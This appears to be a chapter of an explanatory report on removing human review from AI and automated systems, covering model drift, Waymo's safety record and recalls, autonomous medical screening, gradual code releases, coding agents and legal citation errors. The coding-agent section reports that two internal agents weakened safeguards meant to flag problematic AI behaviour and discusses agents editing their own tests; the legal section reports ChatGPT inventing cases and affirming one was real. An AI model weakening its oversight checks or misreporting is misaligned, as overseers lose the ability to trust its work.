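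Clinics have used a similar audit for software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 doctors used such a tool for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). They looked for invented content, omissions, details that didn't belong and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. Such ratings would let a company set a stricter limit for dangerous errors than for harmless ones. In this pilot, the audit supplemented the doctors' own editing.

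### Drift and model updates

A system that has passed every stage can still get worse without anyone deliberately changing it. Drift occurs when the cases, the surrounding software or the model changes over time, making earlier measurements out of date. A shop might start selling furniture, or a programmer might rename a button that the agent uses. T-Tech's software checks every day for unfamiliar screen elements and alerts the team if too many sessions contain them.

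Companies that use a model over the internet may not know when it has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers can update a model or its safety rules without changing its version name. It cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A change in formatting alone could cause such a drop, but it would still break software that runs the code as it arrives.

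Upgrading to a better model can break a working system. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. With every upgrade, performance got reliably worse on some questions and reliably better on others. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on instruction-following questions rose by 1.9 points, but performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of them.

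The next upgrade lowered the score on the same test by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small format differences. A person reading the answers might not have noticed the change, but a program that expects an exact format could have stopped working.

Running the old and new versions on the same requests can reveal such changes. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between two versions as the share of requests for which they choose different outcomes, such as answering or escalating. Suppose an update makes the refund agent approve 30 of 1,000 old requests that it used to escalate, and escalate 30 that it used to approve. Coverage stays the same, but drift is 6%, and staff have 60 cases to inspect. Drift wouldn't reveal a change from a $40 refund to a $400 one, because the agent approves the request both times, so the test must also compare the amounts.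 *RADE* recommends using a fixed set of old requests to find lost abilities and a set of new ones to see how the system performs under changed conditions.

Keeping the old model is a temporary solution, because providers eventually shut models down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined public code changes that moved software away from retired models and estimated that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. Of these late changes, 40% were repairs to live software and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure. In one program for identifying dog breeds, the code hid the error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes mentioned testing the replacement model.

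Longer notice was associated with fewer late changes. Developers made 89% of the changes away from Anthropic's models after the shutdown, when they had been given 60 to 114 days' notice, compared with only 13% for an OpenAI service whose shutdown was announced a year ahead. However, moving off the OpenAI service required more rewriting, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

Having a set of tests ready makes it much quicker to switch to a new model. The company Tursio's first switch took a couple of months, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). With a fixed set of test tasks and a guide for rewriting prompts, the work now takes a couple of weeks. A new model also needs a new confidence threshold, so it should run silently beside the old one, then only make suggestions for a period before it acts alone.

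### Reviewing incidents

When an unattended system makes a serious error, the team should first stop the system from acting unattended on that kind of case and undo what they can. They then have to find out how many other cases went wrong in the same way. Suppose the refund agent refunds a broken lamp twice because the conversation was long and the software cut off the message confirming the first refund. Staff can search for other long conversations with two refunds, including ones no customer has complained about.

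Some rejected suggestions may have causes outside the model. T-Tech analyzed its rejected suggestions and found that up to 26% might have come from how its software assembled and shortened the model's input, which sometimes removed crucial messages. Retraining the model wouldn't restore them. Another 7% came from limits of the setup, such as photographs that a text-only model couldn't see or problems that required a phone call. Those requests belong outside the system's operating limits until developers add the missing abilities.

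The review should also establish why the other safeguards failed. In the lamp example, the payment software could have rejected a second refund for the same item, and the critic may have approved the payment because it saw the same shortened conversation. After the repair, the team adds the case to its permanent tests and returns that kind of request to the suggestion stage. By the 3/n rule, the team would need about 300 correct decisions in a row to show that the error rate is below 1% again.

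## Driverless cars and medical decisions

An error by a driverless car or a diagnostic system can injure someone, so developers can't decide on their own when to withdraw human supervision. A regulator sets conditions for unattended operation and can end it if the system performs badly.

### How a driverless taxi service limits its task

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Their main operating limits are geographical. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company had 13 operating areas in the United States and had allowed its cars on freeways in five of them. In each new area, the cars first drive with a specialist on board, then carry employees without one, and later carry the public. Waymo described driverless test runs on Dallas freeways as the last step before offering those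 routes to riders.

If the car can't continue safely, it slows down, pulls over or stops. It can also contact a remote assistance worker, who provides information about a confusing scene while the software continues to drive. This form of escalation suits a blocked street, but when a child runs into the road there is no time to ask anyone, so the software has to respond by itself.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

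The obvious way to show that a driverless car is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that it would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. This follows from applying the 3/n rule to the American fatality rate at the time, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

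A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, and that showing a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion. They concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale.

Their calculation assumes nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes later work on how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had in the car. It calls this approach more realistic because developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, but warns that strong claims remain hard to prove.

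A simplified example shows why. Suppose a car has either a tenth of the human fatality rate or twice the human rate, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. The safer car has a 90% chance of doing this and the more dangerous one an 11% chance. The effect on an assessor depends on what the assessor believed beforehand:

| Confidence that the car is the safer kind, before driving | After 100 million miles without a death |
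|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same record would convince one assessor and leave another undecided. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from something other than mileage.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo describes it as a formal explanation of how a developer determines that its cars can operate on public roads without a human driver. The main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The developer breaks this claim down by hazard, sets an acceptance criterion for each, and presents test results to show that the system meets the criteria.

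For example, the argument for deploying a driverless car in a new city might include the claim that the car responds safely to closed lanes. That claim would depend on others, such as that the car recognises cones, gives closures priority over less urgent concerns, and stops if it enters a closed lane by mistake. Simulations, track tests and supervised driving could each support a different part. If one test fails, an assessor can see which claims no longer hold.

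This makes a safety case more useful than a single error rate, but the case covers only hazards that somebody thought of. The developer usually writes the case and runs most of the tests, so an outside reviewer has to judge both the evidence and what is missing.

California now requires a safety case as well as test miles. Under rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in April 2026, developers must test first with a safety driver and then without one. For ordinary cars, each phase must cover 50,000 miles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury would rule out only rates above 60 injury crashes per million miles. That is about 16 times the rate of human drivers in Waymo's cities, so the required mileage is enough to detect only a very unsafe system.

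The rules also let officials change a car's operating limits at short notice. During an emergency, they can declare a temporary restricted area that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. The state can also restrict or withdraw permits. Cruise, another driverless taxi company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California Assembly paper.

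### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Its Safety Impact page compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of human drivers:

| Outcome | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
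| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |

Waymo's cars had injury crashes involving pedestrians 93% less often than human drivers, and injury crashes involving cyclists 86% less often. They had only about three serious-injury crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would be about 85% or more.

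The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. These adjustments matter because human crash rates vary greatly. In San Francisco, human drivers had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Waymo's reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, so a company can't assume the overall figure will hold in its next city.

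Waymo's critics, and in some cases Waymo itself, raise several objections to the comparison:

- **Unreported crashes.** The human injury rate includes an upward adjustment because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.
- **Weak competition.** The average driver includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles partly addresses this. Compared with newer human-driven cars, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports. Nobody has the mileage data for a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers.
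- **Limited roads.** Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object to the cars' use of pre-mapped urban roads and to the rarity of catastrophic crashes. The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a separate comparison.
- **Old software.** The results combine every software version since the service began. A new version could be worse for some time before the average showed it.

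Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities alone, and counts them together with serious injuries.

Waymo did the analysis, but other researchers can repeat it from public crash reports and mileage files. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses a method that doesn't depend on mileage. It compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, so it can't show how often either crashes, but its results fit Waymo's finding that some types fall much more than others. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169.

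The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do on the same city streets. It doesn't show how they would perform on freeways, in heavy snow or after the next software update.

### The school bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

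The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way, and the feature overrode the rule to stay stopped and made the car move off.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped bus. Engineers identified the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had new software by 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour, but no car had hit anyone, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. Waymo found it because it also tracked how often its cars passed stopped buses.

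The repair may not have fully fixed the problem. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars and said most of the incidents it was examining had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A company can confirm that new software handles the recorded incidents correctly and still miss other ways the software could make the same mistake.

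### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 where cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

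Five of the Phoenix cases happened on one day, as did all seven near San Francisco. When a person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may still read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. A fleet's errors can therefore happen in groups, like those of several voters using one model.

Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them, and began returning the cars to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports another 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury.

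On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 20 November it announced a recall of 4,488 vehicles while still working on a permanent remedy.

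Narrower operating limits removed the immediate danger without ending the service, because the cars could still use ordinary streets. Waymo had responded similarly to an earlier software fault that could let its cars enter flooded roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) records that the recall for that fault covered 3,791 vehicles. Rivers points out that Waymo again relied on restrictions before it had a full repair.

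A third fault shows how specific the remaining cases can be. A Waymo car was following a police officer's hand signals at an intersection when something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had updated the software by 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A list of hazards written in advance could include hand signals but leave out an officer who disappears from view while giving them.

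### Medical systems that act without a clinician

Most medical AI advises a clinician, who makes the decision. The table describes three kinds of system that can act without a clinician reading each case:

| | Diabetic eye screening | Normal chest X-rays | Prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist | Report X-rays that show nothing abnormal | Renew a medicine that the patient already takes |
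| Operating limits | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease | X-rays that the system rates as clearly normal | About 190 common medicines, excluding controlled drugs |
| Fallback | Take a new photograph or refer the patient | Leave the X-ray to a radiologist | Pass the request to a physician |
| Remaining human role | Staff take the photographs, and specialists examine referred patients | Radiologists read all other X-rays | Physicians review early renewals and doubtful cases |

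A diagnostic system's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it detects, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. The residual error rate depends on both, and on how common the disease is.

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment helps, but many patients never have the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend. In 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial of IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office. Staff with a few hours of training photographed 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The system then either referred the patient to a specialist or recommended another test in a year. Specialists at a separate reading centre examined more detailed images to establish the correct diagnosis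 for each patient.

Among the 819 people with complete results, sensitivity was 87.2% (the trial's target was 85%) and specificity was 90.7% (the target was 82.5%). But the 95% interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%, so the true value could be below 85%. The system could give a result for 96.1% of patients, and the others would need a referral.

Suppose the system screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. It will refer about 87 of those 100, along with about 84 healthy people. It will clear the other 829 or so, including 13 who have the disease, so about one in 65 of the people it clears will be cleared wrongly. Most of the people wrongly cleared should be tested again a year later, so a miss does less harm than it would for a disease that progresses within weeks.

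The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, in April 2018. It was the first time the FDA had allowed an AI system to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images. The authorisation excludes pregnant patients and people who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The FDA has since cleared two competitors, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, and American clinics have had a billing code for automated eye examinations since 2021. Use grew slowly at first. Wu and colleagues examined American insurance claims up to June 2023 and found that eye screening was one of only two uses of medical AI with more than 10,000 claims.

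Comparing the system only with a specialist understates its value, because many patients don't see one. In a 2024 trial, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate AI examination or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, but only 22% of the second group did so within six months. At that rate, even a specialist who missed nothing would find only about 22% of the disease, if the patients who came were typical of the rest. A system that tests everyone with 87% sensitivity would find about four times as much. But the patients it refers still have to see a specialist for treatment.

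### Normal chest X-rays

Hospitals take large numbers of chest X-rays, and many show nothing wrong. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. The European certification it received in 2022 lets the company sell it for this purpose, but hospitals must also follow national rules on who may report an X-ray.

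Plesner and colleagues tested the system in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three specialist radiologists judged 1,100 of them abnormal and 429 normal. The system flagged 1,090 of the abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It would have reported 120 of the normal ones without a radiologist, a specificity of 28%. The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, perhaps partly because radiologists don't mention every minor or already known finding.

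The system had a sensitivity of 99.1%, but ten of the 130 X-rays it would have reported as normal were abnormal, a residual error rate of 7.7%. Only one of the ten had a critical abnormality. The error rate was high because 72% of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays. If only 28% had, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a residual error rate of 1.2%, and the system could handle 20% of all X-rays instead of 8.5%. A clinic that mostly sees healthy people could therefore gain much more from the same software than a hospital ward.

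In a second study, published in 2024, Plesner and colleagues measured how many more normal X-rays a different system could report if it were allowed to miss more abnormal ones. At a sensitivity of 99.9%, it could report 24.5% of normal X-rays. Lowering the sensitivity to 99.0% almost doubled that share, to 47.1%, but lowering it further to 98.0% raised the share only to 52.7%.

The second study also compared how serious the errors were. When the researchers set the system to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports had, 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. Missed critical findings therefore need their own limit, as critical errors do in Lonkar's proposal for document readers.

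### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that the health technology company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one. The system asks patients about their condition and medicines, then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the request to a physician. The programme covers about 190 medicines for long-term conditions. It excludes injections, medicines for attention deficit disorder, and controlled drugs such as strong painkillers.

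Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can issue others in that class without prior approval. If all 250 are right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%, so the reviews can expose common mistakes but not a dangerous drug interaction that affects one patient in 5,000.

Doctronic also told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. With a sample of that size, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 1.8%. Agreement doesn't prove that either the system or the physicians were right, and urgent care cases are only indirect evidence about renewals, where the system has to notice when a familiar medicine is no longer suitable.

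The programme's legal basis is narrower than the FDA's authorisation of eye screening. Utah runs it through a state office that can temporarily relax state rules for companies testing AI. The office can't waive federal law, under which the FDA regulates medical software, and its decision doesn't apply in other states. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI system prescribe medicines if both the FDA and the state concerned had authorised the system.

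Handing a request to a physician is usually the safer choice, but it can cause harm. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a reply may be worse off than one who gets an imperfectly reviewed renewal. Physicians therefore need enough time for the cases the system hands them.

### Time to act and time to discover errors

A driverless car has to act within moments, so it can't hand the hardest parts of a journey to a person, and its fallback must work without help. Stopping is often safe on a quiet street but can cause a crash in a fast freeway lane. A medical system can usually refuse a case and let a person decide hours or days later. If a radiology system doesn't report an X-ray, for example, the X-ray stays in the queue. Its developers can therefore set a very cautious threshold and accept that the system will report only a small share of X-rays.

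A driverless car's errors come to light sooner than a diagnostic system's. The car's sensors record a collision at once, and the company can inspect the video the same day. If an eye screening system wrongly clears a patient, nobody may know until the next examination a year later, and if the patient doesn't return, the error may never be counted. Complaints are therefore a poor way to detect diagnostic errors, so a clinic has to ask specialists to re-examine a random sample of the patients the system cleared. With the figures from the screening example, a sample of 300 should contain about five missed cases.

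Trials of a size that regulators can reasonably demand also reveal less about driverless cars than about eye screening systems. About 200 participants in the eye trial had the disease, which was enough to measure a sensitivity near 87% to within about five percentage points. Human drivers travel about 92 million miles per death, so no trial of similar size could measure a driverless car's fatality rate. Developers can therefore prove most of an eye screening system's accuracy before release, while much of the evidence about a car's rarest failures arrives only after it is on public roads.

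## Software, legal and records work

In most office work, no regulator decides when people can stop checking an AI system's work, so the company using it usually decides. The decision depends on how much of the result a machine can check, how soon people notice errors and whether they can undo them.

Software errors are fairly easy to catch and undo. Other programs can test a code change before release, a bad change often causes visible failures within minutes, and the old version can usually replace the new one. In legal work, a machine can confirm that a cited case exists but can't reliably tell whether it supports the argument, and an error in a contract may stay hidden until a dispute years later. When an office sorts injury reports into categories, a wrong category may never be noticed, but it is easy to correct as long as the original report survives.

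### How a code change goes live without approval

Programmers normally review each other's code changes before they reach users. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that AI agents now produce code so quickly that this review is becoming the next bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and developers then review it.

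A company that wants to skip the review can rely on a gradual release, a method that programmers used long before AI agents. Suppose an agent changes the checkout page of an online shop where customers attempt 100,000 purchases a day:

1. **Tests.** Software tests run on the change, and any failure sends it back to the agent.
2. **Release to a few users.** The new version handles 1% of purchases for a day, while the old version handles the rest.
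3. **Monitoring.** Software compares the two versions on measures such as speed, error messages and the share of purchases that fail.
4. **Automatic reversal.** If the new version does clearly worse, the software switches everyone back to the old one. Otherwise the new version's share rises in steps, for example to 5%, 25% and then 100%.

Suppose 1% of purchases normally fail and a defect doubles that rate. Among the first 1,000 purchases, the shop should expect 20 failures instead of 10. If the software reverses the change after 18 failures, it has about a 70% chance of catching the defect on the first day, and it will wrongly reverse about 1.4% of harmless changes. A defect missed on the first day will almost certainly show up among the next day's 5,000 purchases. By then it will have caused about 60 purchases to fail, compared with 1,000 a day if the shop had released the change to everyone.

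This works only for faults that affect something the software measures. If the new page charges the wrong tax, customers may still complete their purchases and no alarm will go off. A rare fault may not occur on the first day, and a fault in the monthly invoices can't appear until the end of the month.

Reversing a change also restores only the code. It can't recall an email or, as PocketOS found, bring back a deleted database. Programmers therefore often split a change that removes data into two releases. The first stops using the old data but keeps it, and the second deletes it some weeks later, once nobody needs to reverse the first. A company can let the first go live automatically and require a person to approve the second.

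In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to all its customers at once. No AI agent was involved; an automatic checker had approved the file because of a bug. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. Many couldn't restart to receive the corrected version, so people had to repair them by hand. Releasing the file gradually, starting with 1% of the computers, would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

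An agent that writes code may also be able to change the safeguards that check its work. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If an agent can edit the tests or raise the number of failures that triggers a reversal, passing those checks is weak evidence that its code works. A person therefore needs to approve changes to the tests and the failure limit, even if other changes can go through without approval.

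### How often coding agents succeed alone

A company's coding agents may be ready to work alone on one kind of task and far from ready on another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its own researchers' tasks without human help:

| Task | Period | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| | October 2026 | 46% |
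| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Monitoring one mostly involves reading measurements and reporting anything unusual. Code that runs models for users, however, has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. This difference may explain much of the gap between 79% and 25%.

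The rise since March is harder to interpret. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's caution that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents. The success rate would rise even with the same agents if researchers have learned which tasks agents handle well. If they now hand over harder tasks, the figures understate the agents' improvement.

None of these figures is a residual error rate, because an agent that gives up and reports it wastes some time but breaks nothing. In the worst case, every failure produces finished but wrong work. Suppose all outputs then go through a checker like the one in the refund example, which detects 90% of errors and rejects 5% of right outputs. With 79% success, 2.7% of the accepted outputs would be wrong. With 25% success, 24% would be wrong, so the same checker would be far from adequate.

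Google reports that people remain involved in its work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. People can stay involved even when AI writes most of the code, because a programmer can direct a change without typing it.

### Companies become more cautious

Surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that companies became less willing to skip human review during the summer of 2026. In August, 56% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they already let some changes go live on automatic tests alone or were working to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The August figure combines 32% who already allowed it for specific low-risk agents or changes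 with 24% who were working towards it. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If the July group was about as large, the margin on the difference is about 12 points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a 19-point fall. But the July figure is uncertain, because VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published that month and based on 157 companies, puts the share at two thirds.

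The two samples are only roughly comparable. Both consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who volunteered, and the August respondents weren't the same people as in July. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August sample. This difference can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more favourable than the rest in July. If each group had kept its July views, the new mix would have raised the overall share to about 77%, but the share among these buyers fell from 88% to 61%. The samples could still differ in other ways, such as industry or company size, and volunteers from one publication's audience may not represent companies in general.

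Plumb says that the data don't establish why respondents became more cautious. Bad experiences are one possible reason. Among organisations that test agents before release, 61% said that at least one AI agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer in the past year. This doesn't measure how often tests miss problems, because a company with one such failure in 200 releases counts the same as a company with one in two. When asked which reliability investment would grow most, 30% chose human review and 21% chose automatic evaluation.

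### Whether a cited case exists

A lawyer's written argument cites earlier court decisions. Each citation implies that the decision exists and that it supports the lawyer's point. Ordinary code can do almost all of the work of checking that the decision exists. The citation gives the parties' names and the volume and page where the decision appears, and the code can look these up in a database.

The code has to compare case names as well as volume and page numbers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers relied on six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of these, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had the volume and page number of a real but unrelated decision. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it said yes. A database search would have exposed the error. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

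Many others have since made the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained about 120 cases in May 2025 and just over 500 by early November, when several new ones were arriving each day. Even at two a day, the total would have passed 1,200 a year later.

The count is a poor guide to how often such errors occur. Courts receive millions of filings a year, nobody knows how many involve AI, and the database includes only invented material that a court noticed and wrote about. Many of the counted filings came from people who represented themselves and may not have had access to legal research tools. The count is probably least complete for filings that misdescribe real decisions, because someone has to read the decision to spot the error.

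### Whether it supports the claim

Code can also help with parts of the second check, by comparing a quotation with the text of the decision and checking legal publishers' records for whether a later court overruled the decision. Judging whether the reasoning supports the lawyer's sentence is harder, because a passage that seems to fit may come from a dissenting judge or summarise an argument that the court went on to reject.

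Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in *Hallucination-Free?* They put about 200 questions to legal research tools in 2024 and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it:

| System | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

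The first three systems search real legal documents, which lowers the risk of invented cases but doesn't prevent other errors. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the legal test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Checking only that the case exists would not have caught this error. Some questions contained deliberate false assumptions, so the error rates on ordinary questions may be lower. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than half the questions, so its low hallucination rate came partly from answering less.

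Later systems seem to do better. In a test that the evaluation company Vals AI published in October 2025, three legal research products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. These scores combine accuracy with the quality of the sources and the usefulness of the answer, so they can't be compared directly with the hallucination rates. They do suggest that lawyers doing legal research without AI also make many mistakes.

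Even a low error rate adds up over a whole document. If a brief has 30 citations and each has an independent 1% chance of not supporting its claim, 26% of such briefs will contain at least one bad citation. To keep 99% of briefs free of bad citations, the system could get at most about one citation in 3,000 wrong. By the 3/n rule, showing that would take about 9,000 checked citations without an error, and no published test of a legal research tool has come close to showing it.

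Checking every citation in a brief doesn't reveal the cases it leaves out. Lawyers in American courts must disclose binding decisions against their client that the other side hasn't mentioned. A system would have to search for those separately, and nobody can tell from the brief alone whether the search was complete.

In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong reason to look for errors, so a false citation may be found within weeks. The lawyer can then correct the brief, but by then the client may have lost credibility with the judge. No opponent checks a contract in the same way, because both sides may want to sign quickly. If an AI system omits a limit on liability, the company may not notice until it faces a claim, and it can't restore the clause unless the other side agrees.

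In federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. A law firm therefore can't leave citation checking entirely to software, however low the error rate. Software can still save the lawyer time by confirming that each cited decision exists, checking the quotations and the decision's later history, and displaying the relevant passage next to each claim. But the lawyer has to read enough of each decision to know who wrote the passage and what the court decided.

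### Coding injury reports

For more than a decade, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has been withdrawing human review from the classification of workplace injuries and illnesses. Its annual survey collects over 200,000 written descriptions, and to count them the bureau has to turn each one into six standard codes. In an example from BLS, a sanitation worker slipped on a wet floor while mopping a gym and fractured an arm. The codes record the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury (a fracture), the part of the body (the arm), the event (a fall), the source (the floor) and any secondary source.

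Until 2014, people assigned every code. The bureau then trained a program on descriptions that its staff had already coded. As BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* explains, the program assigns a code only if its confidence exceeds a set threshold, and people handle the rest. The table shows how coverage grew, using the yearly figures in BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The last column is a simple average over all six kinds of code:

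| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Event | All six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 14% | 42% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 59% | 68% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 73% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 81% | 81% |

The bureau started with occupation and added the other codes over five years. T-Tech expanded its automation of customer support in the same gradual way, but much faster. Better models probably helped as well. In 2018 the bureau replaced a simple statistical model with a neural network, and the share of nature codes it assigned automatically rose from 70% to 94% in a year.

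Coverage fell twice, both times because the work had changed. In 2020, the program had no past examples of covid, so the bureau sent every description containing "covid" or "corona" to its staff. This rule would also flag an injury in Corona, California, but an unnecessary review does little harm. Once staff had coded enough covid cases, the bureau added them to the training data and let the program code new ones.

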